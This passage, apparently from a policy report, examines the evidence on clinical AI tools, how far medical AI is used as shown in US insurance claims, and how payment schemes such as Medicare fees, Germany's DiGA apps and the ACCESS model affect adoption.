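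About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up questions. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient in each group died after a visit in which the software had raised red warnings. The clinician in the group without AI could not see the warnings, and it is unclear whether the clinician in the other group saw them.

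*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the later randomised trial at Penda, which found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days. The trial did confirm the effect on the notes. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and was considerably more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had AI. But when the researchers counted specific actions, they found no improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever, the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the care of malnourished children. This strengthens the suspicion that some of the improvement was in how clinicians wrote their notes.

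The trial's design may have hidden a benefit. Its designers sized it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that comments on notes. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) quotes a member of the research team, Bilal Mateen, who estimates that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some clinicians in its control group had presumably used AI Consult until the week before. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool learned to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared. If that learning lasted, it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

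The trial also added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use, so it was closer to the first month of the earlier study than to the weeks of coaching. The expert panel examined 1,000 red warnings and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. The language model cost about four US cents per patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, so even a small benefit would be worth having. However, the four-cent figure doesn't include the coaching that may be needed to get that benefit.

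## How much tested and authorised AI is used

Even a tool that works well in routine care helps only the patients who get it. In the US, insurance claims are the best public record of how many patients receive AI tools. When a clinic bills for an AI service, the claim includes that service's CPT code, and researchers can search large databases for those codes. They have found that use is very low but growing fast.

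### Counting the claims

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) made the first count of medical AI use across U.S. insurance claims, in *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims*. They searched 16 billion claims, mostly from private insurers, from January 2015 to June 2023 (the published version, *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, gives 11 billion). The FDA had authorised more than 500 medical AI devices by then, but they found only 16 AI procedures with their own billing codes. Their counts add up to about 91,500 AI claims, or roughly six per million of the 16 billion searched.

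FFR-CT, software that estimates blood flow from a coronary CT scan, accounted for 67,306 of these claims. AI that examines the retina for damage from diabetes accounted for another 15,097. Only two other procedures had more than 1,000 claims, and two had none. But half the codes were about a year old or younger. The code for AI-read ECGs had 435 claims after five months.

In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used MarketScan, another database of private insurance claims, and could compare the claims with the number of people insured. Between 2018 and 2023, clinicians used AI software 14,133 times in caring for 8,272 of 15,994,063 eligible adults.

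14,133 ÷ 15,994,063 × 100,000 ≈ 88 uses per 100,000 adults

The six-year total covers about 52 patients per 100,000, but annual use rose from 335 to 6,939 over that period. About 75% of all uses were FFR-CT.

Use was higher in Medicare. *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, by the American law and consulting firm Manatt, reports that 104,769 people received a billed AI service in 2023, up from 2,582 in 2018. Medicare covers roughly 65 million people, so this is about 160 per 100,000. Almost 40,000 of the 2023 patients had an AI-read ECG, and Manatt thinks a Mayo Clinic trial probably explains that number. In Minnesota, where the Mayo Clinic is based, nearly 1,300 in every 100,000 Medicare patients received an AI service, compared with about 14 in Vermont. If Manatt is right, a good part of the 2023 increase came from a study, and it is not yet clear how much of that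 use will continue after the study ends.

A further study covers only radiologists who billed Medicare. They submitted 83,392 AI services between 2018 and 2023, and Medicare paid for 47.4% of them, Morton reports in *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*. Medicare paid for about 78% of the services submitted from 2019 to 2022 (calculated by subtracting the 2018 and 2023 figures from the totals), but only 31.8% of those submitted in 2023. The researchers had no data on the reasons for refusal. Somebody has usually used the software even when Medicare refuses the claim, so a count of paid claims understates use.

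The newest figures come from Serif Health, which sells data on medical prices. *AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Pajerowski, 2026) tracked 21 groups of AI codes in a national sample of claims up to December 2025.

| Source | Who or what it counts | First figure | Latest figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Uses among privately insured adults | 335 (2018) | 6,939 (2023) | 21-fold |
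| Morton | Services that radiologists submitted to Medicare | 1,507 (2018) | 53,586 (2023) | 36-fold |
| Manatt | Medicare patients who received a billed AI service | 2,582 (2018) | 104,769 (2023) | 41-fold |
| Pajerowski | Patients per month in a sample of claims | 6,300 (January 2024) | Almost 17,000 (December 2025) | 2.7-fold |

### Fast growth from almost nothing

Use is growing rapidly but is still very low compared with the number of people who could benefit. Among the privately insured adults, it grew by about 83% a year. If it kept growing at that pace for five more years, it would reach about 144,000 uses a year, which is still less than one for every 100 of the 16 million adults.

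A rate per 100,000 insured adults understates use among the people who might need these tools. Zhang and colleagues counted adults as "eligible" if they had been insured for long enough, and most of them had no need of a heart scan. But use of the AI eye examination was low even among adults with diabetes. The study counted only about 3,560 uses of AI apart from FFR-CT. Even if all of them were eye examinations and only one adult in 20 had diabetes, a deliberately low guess, fewer than one in 200 adults with diabetes had the AI examination in the three years after its code took effect.

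The use of FFR-CT is harder to judge, because the analysis helps only when a CT scan leaves doubt about blood flow. Even with national funding in England, fewer than one in ten patients who had a coronary CT scan also had the analysis. Some of the others may have needed it, but many presumably didn't.

A new product may also be little used because it is still spreading, not because it has stalled. Serif Health's more recent sample shows somewhat slower growth, of about 68% a year. By late 2025, about 1,000 clinicians a month in that sample were billing for these services, while more than 200,000 organisations had agreed prices for them with insurers. This comparison exaggerates the gap between those that could bill and those that do, because it sets individual clinicians in a sample against organisations in full price lists, and a price list can include services that a practice has never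 offered. Still, a lack of agreed prices can't be what holds most of those organisations back.

The claims also provide a weak test of whether a payer with a single budget adopts more AI. Some Medicare patients belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a fixed sum per member and keep what they save. If savings led to adoption, these members should get more AI than patients in ordinary Medicare, but Manatt found similar rates of use in both groups.

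### What billing records miss

Insurance claims leave out most medical AI, because software appears in them only if it has its own billing code and somebody bills for it. Wu and colleagues explain that hospitals use the same code for computer-aided detection in mammography whether the software is a current deep-learning model or an older type from the 1990s. Researchers therefore can't tell from claims how far the newer software has spread. The CPT data also miss Medicare's payments for Viz.ai's stroke software, which were made through a special supplement for hospital inpatients, and they miss unpaid pilots, which generate no claims.

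Zhang and colleagues add software that comes built into scanners and software that hospitals run on their own systems or through the electronic patient record. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis alarm, an example of the last group, on large numbers of patients, but every study in the table would count that use as zero. Use of medical AI is therefore higher than the claims suggest, possibly many times higher. Most imaging AI will probably never have a code, so newer claims won't fix the undercount.

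Smaller errors in the other direction overstate use. Wu and colleagues applied a generous test, counting a product as AI if its manufacturer or a third party, such as an insurer, described it that way. And an insurance claim can show that the software ran, but not that a doctor used the result.

### Buying a tool and being satisfied with it

Surveys can cover software that nobody bills for, but the results depend heavily on who responds. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* uses a US Census Bureau survey that asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. In 2025, 8.3% of health care firms said yes, compared with 11.6% in finance and insurance and 23.2% in information services. Yet Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, reports an AMA survey in which 81% of physicians were using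 AI. Some of the gap is due to the year between the surveys, since use in health care had begun to climb faster at the start of 2025. More of it is probably due to counting firms instead of physicians, because the Census figures count a two-person practice and a hospital group with thousands of doctors as one firm each.

Few surveys ask whether the tools were any good. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 43 US health systems surveyed in autumn 2024. Of these, 90% had deployed AI for imaging at least in part, but they reported limited success with it in diagnosis. Many had also deployed software that predicts which patients are at risk, for example of sepsis. Only 38% reported a high degree of success with this software, compared with 53% for AI that helps with clinical documentation. These are executives' own judgements,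 often made soon after the purchase, but they suggest that counting buyers overstates how many hospitals are happy with their tools.

Large urban hospitals use AI more than other hospitals do. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, cite several studies that found less use of AI in rural hospitals, non-teaching hospitals and hospitals in poorer areas. Wu and colleagues found that median household income was above $100,000 in 32% of the postal areas where clinics billed for AI, compared with 17% of the areas in a random sample of other claims. The share of areas that were urban barely differed between the two groups (89% and 87%), since most medical care of any kind takes place in or near cities.

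Marketing may widen the gap between hospitals. Bergman and colleagues found that makers of AI devices gave clinicians $59.3 million in meals, fees, travel and other benefits between 2017 and 2023. After adjustment for other differences, hospitals with at least 400 beds were 76% more likely than those with fewer than 100 to have a doctor who received such benefits. This partly reflects size alone, because larger hospitals have more doctors who could receive them. Companies may also be responding to existing demand rather than creating it.

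### AI that writes visit notes

Hospitals were buying ambient scribes quickly while authorised diagnostic software spread slowly. An ambient scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note, which the clinician then corrects and signs. It is assistive in the broad sense, but it does not diagnose, and no insurer pays for it separately. In *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Delivery Systems* (2025), PHTI expected the adoption of scribes to be one of the fastest of any technology in the history of health care.

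That report appeared in March 2025. The first randomised trial of scribes came out eight months later. By then, thousands of facilities already had scribes, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla or their usual way of writing notes.

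| Study | Design | Time | Burnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Randomised trial, 238 physicians, two months | Nabla cut time per note by 9.5%; DAX had no significant effect | Scores improved by about 7% with either product |
| UW Health trial | Clinicians started in random order, 66 clinicians, 24 weeks | 21 minutes less in notes and 30 minutes less work outside hours | Down 20% |
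| Mass General Brigham | More than 1,800 users and 6,770 non-users, not randomised | 16 minutes less documentation a day; no significant change outside hours | Not reported |
| *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* | 263 clinicians before and after, no control group | Less documentation after hours | Share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days |

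Rethinking Clinical Trials describes the second trial, from Wisconsin, and Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes the comparison at five hospitals. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports the largest fall in burnout but has the weakest design, and some of that fall may be regression to the mean.

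The time savings are modest. With Nabla, the average note took 41 seconds less than before, but the control group's notes also took 18 seconds less, so the net saving was 23 seconds. A doctor who wrote, say, 20 notes a day would save less than eight minutes. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, rates the certainty of the time saving as low, and its pooled estimate is compatible with a large saving or with none. The evidence on burnout looks somewhat better. A third randomised trial, cited in *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, also found a reduction. But participants in such trials know whether they have a scribe, and those who like it may give more positive answers about their work in general. Physicians in Lukac and colleagues' study also reported that the notes "occasionally" contained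 clinically significant errors.

Adoption of scribes is very high, but clinicians in practices that have bought them use them in only about a third of visits. In Lukac and colleagues' trial, physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%. At the five hospitals, only 32% of users turned the scribe on in more than half their visits, and these users saved about three times as much documentation time as the average user.

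### Why scribes spread without a dedicated payment

Clinics can earn money from scribes through the fees they already charge. UCSF researchers compared 698 physicians who used scribes with 867 who didn't. The users billed 5.8% more relative value units, the points Medicare uses to set physicians' fees. The increase was worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They saw 2.8% more patients, so about half the gain came from billing more per visit. The five-hospital study found a smaller gain of $167 a month per clinician. Neither study assigned scribes at random, and physicians who volunteer for new software may already be busier or keener.

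Owens (2026), in *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*, quotes PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, as saying that administrative uses of AI "are not regulated, and they can make money for the entities that adopt them". An AI scribe can therefore skip several steps that a diagnostic tool has to pass, including authorisation, a billing code and coverage. Clinicians also notice the benefit themselves on the day they use it.

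This is the wrong-pocket problem in reverse, since the hospital gains and the insurer may pay. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports a PwC survey in which nearly 70% of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three causes of rising costs. Insurers have an interest in saying so, and the companies that make billing tools blame the billing system instead (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). But Pearson told Trang (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that "scribes are increasing coding intensity", meaning that doctors bill for more or costlier services per visit. Some of the increase may be proper payment for work that doctors used to do without recording it. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health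 are only now starting to study how scribes affect spending.

### Chatbots that nobody had to buy

Chatbots can spread without a hospital deciding to adopt them. OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, is free to clinicians and earns money from advertising. The company said in 2025 that more than 40% of US physicians used it daily. Philips' *AI in healthcare has moved past the hype* reports that 72% of clinicians use their own AI tools when their employer's fall short. Both companies have a commercial interest in AI use, so the exact percentages deserve some doubt. The AMA has less of a stake, but its 81% figure covers every kind of AI, including scribes.

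Patients use chatbots far more than any authorised device. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Many were surely asking about diet and exercise rather than illness, but if only one in 100 asked about a medical problem, that would still be 2.3 million people a week, far more than the number of Medicare patients who received a billed AI service in the whole of 2023. People adopted chatbots without waiting for evidence that they help, and the experiment by Bean and colleagues found no benefit from consulting one.

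### Proof of benefit and the speed of adoption

Scribes and chatbots spread before there were good trials of them, so proof of benefit did not drive their adoption. Use of billed services doesn't closely follow the evidence either. FFR-CT is billed far more than any other, although the FORECAST trial found no significant cost saving. It had a head start, because its billing codes date from 2018 and most others from 2021 or later. It also paid well. Wu and colleagues report a national Medicare rate of $930.34 for FFR-CT in a doctor's office and $45.36 for the AI eye examination.

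Proof of benefit may still matter for tools that depend on payment from insurers. Radiology Business gives the lack of studies showing a clear benefit to patients as the main reason insurers don't pay for most imaging AI. A hospital can try a scribe for a month and ask its doctors whether they want to keep it, but it can't learn that way whether software that detects cancers earlier saves lives. That takes years and many thousands of patients. Even for scribes, doctors' impressions are not a reliable guide. The physicians with DAX reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload, but they spent about as long on their notes as the control group.

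## What happened when payment rules changed

If a lack of payment holds tools back, use should rise soon after somebody starts to pay. Changes in payment rules can test this because the fee changes while the tool stays much the same. These natural experiments are imperfect, since a new fee usually applies to a whole country at once and leaves no comparison group. But the results range so widely, from near-universal use to almost none, that they still provide considerable evidence about when payment works.

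### Mammography software that nearly every clinic bought

Early computer-aided detection (CAD) programs for mammography marked suspicious spots for a second look after the radiologist had read the image once. The FDA approved the first one in 1998, and Medicare began to pay extra for each use in the early 2000s. Joshua Fenton and colleagues found that clinics used CAD for 3.6% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms in 2001 and 60.5% in 2006. By 2008, about nine in ten American clinics with digital mammography had CAD.

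The fee was small. Constance Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year, or roughly $10 for each of the nearly 40 million mammograms Americans had. But CAD took clinics very little effort because it ran on images radiologists were already reading, and a busy clinic could collect the fee thousands of times a year.

Payment was probably not the only reason CAD spread. Clinics were replacing film with digital images in the same years, which made CAD easier to run, and some radiologists may have worried about being sued for missing a cancer that the software would have marked. England provides a rough comparison. Screening units there got no fee for each use, and CAD remained rare even after a trial published in 2008 found that one radiologist with CAD detected 198 of 227 cancers, while two radiologists working together detected 199. However, English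 units already had a working system of double reading, so they had less reason to change.

American women gained little from computer-aided detection (CAD). Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 on 43 clinics, seven of which had introduced CAD. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear increase in the number of cancers found. A larger study by Lehman and colleagues, published in 2015, compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. They caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

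Neither study randomised women. In Fenton's Medicare analysis, women with invasive cancer were somewhat more likely to have it found at an early stage if their clinic used CAD. The software may therefore have had some value, but this result is weak justification for more than a decade of extra payments. These programs were also much weaker than the software in the MASAI trial, so their failure doesn't show that current mammography AI fails too.

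Medicare has since folded the CAD fee into its standard payment for a mammogram. A clinic now receives the same amount with or without the software, and claims no longer show which clinics use it.

### An eye examination and a stroke alert

Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms, and many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination. With autonomous screening, staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eye, and software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. The FDA authorised the first such product in 2018. A billing code for this screening, CPT 92229, took effect in January 2021, and a national Medicare price followed a year later.

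Patients seem to benefit from having the examination on the spot. In a randomised trial with 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. At Johns Hopkins, the share of patients with diabetes who had their eyes tested rose by 7.6 percentage points more at clinics that introduced the AI than at clinics that didn't. Both results are about examinations rather than saved sight, but treatment for diabetic eye disease works well when it starts early.

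This tool had a billing code, a price and decent evidence, but private insurance claims show that fewer than one in 200 adults with diabetes had the AI examination in the three years after the code began. An example with invented costs suggests why. Suppose a clinic buys a camera for $15,000 and pays the software company $25 per examination. Medicare's fee is about $45, which leaves $20 per examination to cover the camera and staff time.

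$15,000 ÷ $20 = 750 examinations

A clinic with 150 suitable patients a year would need five years to recover the price of the camera. A fee that is high enough for a large clinic can therefore be much too low for a small one, whose patients may be the ones who live far from an eye specialist. Mammography clinics in 2002 didn't have this problem because they already had the patients, the images and the radiologist.

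The payment for stroke software worked differently. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors may be able to pull it out through a tube, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. Viz.ai's software looks for these blockages on a CT scan and sends an alert to the specialist's phone. From October 2020, Medicare paid hospitals a temporary supplement of up to $1,040 per patient for using it. The supplement covers at most 65% of a new technology's cost, so the $1,040 maximum implies a cost of $1,600 per patient. Hospitals get the supplement only if the patient's stay costs more than Medicare's usual payment.

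However, hospitals pay for such software by subscription. At a hypothetical price of $25,000 a year, a hospital with 15 eligible patients spends about $1,670 on each, while one with 100 spends $250. A flat supplement per patient could therefore cover less than a small hospital's cost and several times a large hospital's.

The company says more than 1,000 hospitals now use its software, and many of them bought it when they could expect little or no supplement. The supplement probably helped the software get started. But large stroke centres also earn money from clot removals, so an alert that brings them patients sooner can be worth buying without a supplement. In a randomised trial at four Houston hospitals, the software cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by about 11 minutes. The trial included 243 patients, too few to determine whether the software helped more patients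 recover well.

### Remote monitoring and mental health software

Medicare's payments for remote monitoring produced the fastest growth since mammography CAD. Patients measure their blood pressure, weight or blood sugar at home, a device sends the readings to a clinic, and staff respond when necessary. Medicare introduced its main billing codes for remote monitoring in 2018 and 2019. According to the inspector general of the US health department, the number of Medicare patients receiving it rose from about 55,000 in 2019 to 570,000 in 2022, and payments rose from $15 million to $311 million.

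The pandemic must explain part of that increase, because patients were avoiding clinics and Medicare had relaxed its rules. The inspector general also found that 43% of the patients did not receive all three parts of the service: help with setup, the device itself and management of their treatment. Some may have needed only one or two parts, but one would also expect this result if companies were collecting fees for devices whose readings nobody used.

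Patients may still have benefited a little. A study of Medicare patients with high blood pressure compared practices that used remote monitoring heavily with similar practices that didn't. Patients at the high-use practices filled slightly more prescriptions and had fewer emergencies related to blood pressure, but their care cost more.

Many practices hire outside companies to run the monitoring for them, and CMS wants to restrict these arrangements. Landi (2026) reports in *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027* that in November 2026 CMS delayed the restriction until 2029 instead of imposing it immediately. The companies therefore keep their business, which depends on monthly fees, for at least two more years.

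Since January 2025, Medicare's codes for digital mental health treatment have let clinicians bill for supplying certain FDA-authorised therapy software and for the time they spend managing its use. But Medicare set no national price for supplying the software. Regional contractors decide what to pay, so a clinician may have to buy the product before knowing how much Medicare will pay for it. The codes came too late for Pear, which went bankrupt in 2023.

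### Germany's prescription apps

Germany went much further. A 2019 law gave everyone with statutory health insurance, around 73 million people, a right to approved health apps, called DiGA (*digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*). Doctors can prescribe them, and patients with a suitable diagnosis can also ask their insurer directly. The insurer sends the patient a code to enter in the app, then pays the manufacturer, usually for 90 days of use.

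The federal medicines agency, BfArM, decides within three months whether to list an app. The manufacturer must show that the app is safe, protects personal data and has a "positive effect on care". This can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how patients manage their illness or find their way through the health system. If the evidence isn't ready, BfArM can list the app provisionally for a year, provided early data make a benefit plausible and the manufacturer has a plan for a proper study. It can extend the provisional listing by up to another year. Most DiGAs have entered the list provisionally.

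Provisional listing is a sensible answer to the circular problem with American billing codes, in which wide use depends on payment that itself requires wide use. It moves the risk from the manufacturer to the insurer, which may spend up to two years paying for an app that turns out not to work.

In the first year or so, doctors and insurers issued about 50,000 codes to activate apps, and patients redeemed 39,000 of them (78%). By the end of 2023, patients had redeemed about 374,000 codes in total, at a cost of €126 million.

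374,000 ÷ 73,000,000 ≈ 0.5%

Even if every code had gone to a different person, only one insured person in 200 would have used a DiGA over more than three years. Many of the 73 million had no condition that a listed app treats, so the share among suitable patients was certainly higher, and use has kept growing since. But payment was in place throughout, so neither an insurer's refusal nor the lack of a code can explain the slow start. Doctors first had to learn which apps existed and come to trust them.

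The insurers' national association has criticised the scheme from the beginning. It argues that insurers were paying high prices for apps without proof of benefit. Manufacturers may set their own price for the first year, and they charged more than €500 on average. Negotiated prices afterwards averaged a little over €200. This fall supports the association's complaint, though a buyer that represents nearly the whole country can also push prices below what a small company needs to survive.

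Permanently listed apps usually have evidence from randomised trials, which most FDA-authorised AI lacks. However, many of these trials compared the app with usual care or a waiting list, and an insurer pays for a redeemed code whether the patient uses the app for three months or three days. A 2024 law therefore requires that, from 2026, at least 20% of the price depend on performance. Manufacturers must also report how long and how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how they rate their health. For an app that costs €220, 20% is €44, which is a mild incentive. If contracts reward use more than health, manufacturers may focus on sending reminders.

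### How ACCESS pays for results

American fee schedules pay for activity, so a clinic that uses software to replace visits loses the fees for those visits. PHTI's *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), which summarises a workshop with insurers, health systems and developers, concludes that adding AI to such a system would raise costs, because software can produce billable work at almost no extra expense. One clinician at the workshop hoped to move beyond assistive AI because reviewing its recommendations between visits was extra work and took time that could have gone to a visit that earned a fee.

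ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) is Medicare's attempt to pay for better health instead. The ten-year test began on 5 July 2026. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* explains that organisations receive a regular payment for managing a patient's condition and may choose how to do it. They don't have to use AI, but the rates are low enough to make it hard to rely mainly on staff. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the maximum for each patient until the end of 2027:

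| Track | Conditions | First year | Follow-on year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, chronic kidney disease, heart and artery disease | $420 | $210 |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain in muscles, bones or joints | $180 | None |
| Behavioural health | Depression, anxiety | $180 | $90 |

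Medicare pays 80% of these amounts. The patient owes the other 20%, though an organisation may waive it if it does so for everyone.

Take an organisation with 100 patients in their first year on the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track. Medicare's share is $288 per patient, or $24 a month, as CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) sets out. That makes $28,800 for the group. Medicare pays half of it, $14,400, in monthly instalments and holds back the rest until the year is over. If at least 50 of the 100 patients meet all their targets, the organisation receives the full amount. Suppose that only 40 do:

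40% ÷ 50% = 80% of the full payment

0.80 × $28,800 = $23,040

$23,040 − $14,400 = $8,640 still to come

If only 20 patients met their targets, the same formula would give 40% of the full payment. But CMS limits the reduction to half, so the organisation would keep the $14,400 it already had and get nothing more. It could also lose its place in the programme.

Medicare makes a separate reduction if more than 10% of the patients get certain substitute services elsewhere, such as a new course of physiotherapy while an ACCESS organisation is treating their back pain. On the behavioural track, the digital mental health codes count as substitutes. Medicare applies only the larger of the two reductions. In the example, if 15 of the 100 patients had used a substitute, the reduction for substitutes would have been about 6%, so Medicare would have applied only the 20% reduction for missed targets.

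The 50% requirement is stricter than it sounds because a patient counts as a success only if every required measure is on target. Someone with high blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol and obesity has three targets to meet. If 75% of such patients met each target, and the results were independent, only 42% would meet all three.

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.42

A patient who takes one medicine reliably is likely to take the others too, so the results are probably linked and the true share would be somewhat higher. Patients who leave or stop responding count as failures unless they have moved away or become ineligible. An organisation therefore can't improve its figures by reporting only on the people who finished, as an app maker can.

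The targets depend on where the patient starts. A patient with a systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) of 152 has to lower it by 15 points, to 137, or get it below 130, while one who starts at 126 only has to stay below 130. This gives organisations less reason to avoid patients who are far from healthy. But it also lets them earn money for improvements they didn't cause, since some unusually high readings will fall anyway through regression to the mean, and depression often lifts without treatment. Organisations on the behavioural and musculoskeletal tracks may also submit a patient's final score up to 180 days early, and the success still counts if the patient then gets worse.

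To measure how much of the improvement ACCESS causes, CMS may randomly assign a small share of the people who try to enrol to a control group that keeps ordinary Medicare. Few of the earlier payment changes had a comparable control group. If CMS had used one for mammography CAD, it might have learned within a few years that the fee was buying very little benefit.

### Who joined, and when results will come

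About 150 organisations joined the first group, including the AI doctor start-up Doctronic and the device makers Withings and Whoop, but several of the largest digital health companies did not. In Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*, the president of Omada Health says the rates don't cover the cost of good care, while a start-up founder says companies should "stop whining about the reimbursement rates" and deliver care more efficiently.

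Both could be right about their own companies. The digital diabetes programmes in the Peterson study cost about $49 per member per month, while ACCESS pays at most $35 a month for diabetes in the first year and $17.50 in a follow-on year. A company with many human coaches would lose money at those rates, while one that relies mostly on software might not, but may have less evidence that its approach works. Ashul Govil, the medical director of one participant, Story Health, told Fierce Healthcare that most of the 150 had never really delivered care or shown any patient outcomes.

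Even the low rates may be too high for Medicare. The Peterson study estimated savings of $6 to $15 per member per month, less than half the first-year rate. Savings could be larger for Medicare patients, who are older and sicker. But a patient's regular doctor can also bill Medicare about $30 for reviewing an update from the ACCESS organisation, up to roughly $100 a year. On the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track, that maximum would add about a third to the $288 that Medicare pays the organisation.

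Most hospitals and medical practices have little reason to join, because an ACCESS organisation can't bill Medicare in the ordinary way for the same patients. PHTI expects ACCESS to speed up AI use mainly among new companies outside the traditional system. If that happens, ACCESS will show whether payment can create new services, but reveal much less about whether it persuades existing clinics to change.

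ACCESS has no results yet. The first patients enrolled in July 2026, so their first year ends in July 2027 at the earliest, and organisations then have 60 days to submit final measurements. Even early reports on depression or pain can't arrive before January 2027. CMS is nevertheless adding four tracks in spring 2027, for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and giving up tobacco (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Insurers covering 165 million Americans have also promised to adopt a similar payment model by 2028, with at most one full year of results to go on.

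### Software as a service, and a lower bar for entry

The FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) can allow patients to use a digital device before it is authorised. Manufacturers can ask the agency not to enforce its authorisation requirement for a device that ACCESS organisations use. In return, they agree on a plan to limit the risks and collect data on how the device performs, which may later support an application for authorisation. Patients must consent to using a device that is part of a pilot.

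TEMPO resembles Germany's provisional listing, but it relaxes a different requirement. A DiGA needs a European safety certificate before any patient gets it, though its maker can prove its benefit later, whereas a TEMPO device can reach patients before the FDA has authorised it. ACCESS provides some protection against ineffective devices, because an organisation that uses one will probably miss its targets and lose money. It doesn't protect patients from rare harms, which a blood pressure target would not detect.

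Device and technology companies have also pressed Medicare for a dedicated payment system for FDA-authorised algorithms. Medicare took a step towards this in November 2026 with a payment rule that recognised "Software as a Medical Service", according to Bettelheim (2026) in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*. Officials are still working out how to value such services and have asked the industry for advice, so it is too early to expect any effect on use.

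Buyers, meanwhile, have less to spend. The same month's rules cut doctors' fees by more than CMS had proposed in July, according to Landi. They also raised hospitals' outpatient rates by less than CMS had proposed, according to *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026). A clinic with a shrinking budget may welcome software that earns a fee but will find it harder to pay for anything else.

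In November, CMS also set out its longer-term plans for clinical AI in an eight-page roadmap. It proposes outcome-based payments for AI in chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, and the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates. PHTI warns that paying for outcomes is harder in primary care, where patients have several illnesses and see several clinicians, so it is hard to tell which clinician caused an improvement.

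The roadmap also calls for a "better than today" standard, under which AI has to improve on the care patients now get. The Tony Blair Institute recommends this comparison, which is fairer than expecting software to be perfect. But it works only if someone measures both the AI and current care in ordinary practice. Early studies of mammography CAD suggested that it was better than radiologists alone, and Medicare paid for it for years before large studies found otherwise. A "better than today" standard would have prevented that only if Medicare had kept checking and been willing to stop paying.

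Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, said in September that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing in the short term but that the long-term savings would be worth it (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). The growth in remote monitoring payments makes a short-term rise in costs easy to believe. The long-term savings depend on whether prices fall as software replaces labour, and Medicare's fee schedule does not automatically lower prices when that happens.

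### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Dedicated payment is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to spread. Ambient scribes spread without it because they bring in revenue through existing fees, and stroke centres can profit from faster alerts. However, most eligible Americans with diabetes went without an AI eye examination that Medicare paid for, and Germany's apps reached few people at first despite national coverage.

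The fast cases seem to differ from the slow ones in how much else has to change. A mammography clinic could add CAD to its existing work and earn a little on every image. Remote monitoring required more, but outside companies offered to do most of it. The eye examination requires a clinic to buy a camera, train staff and find time during visits, all for a fee of $45. This fits the view that software is a small part of a larger change, though a high enough fee can persuade somebody else to organise the rest.

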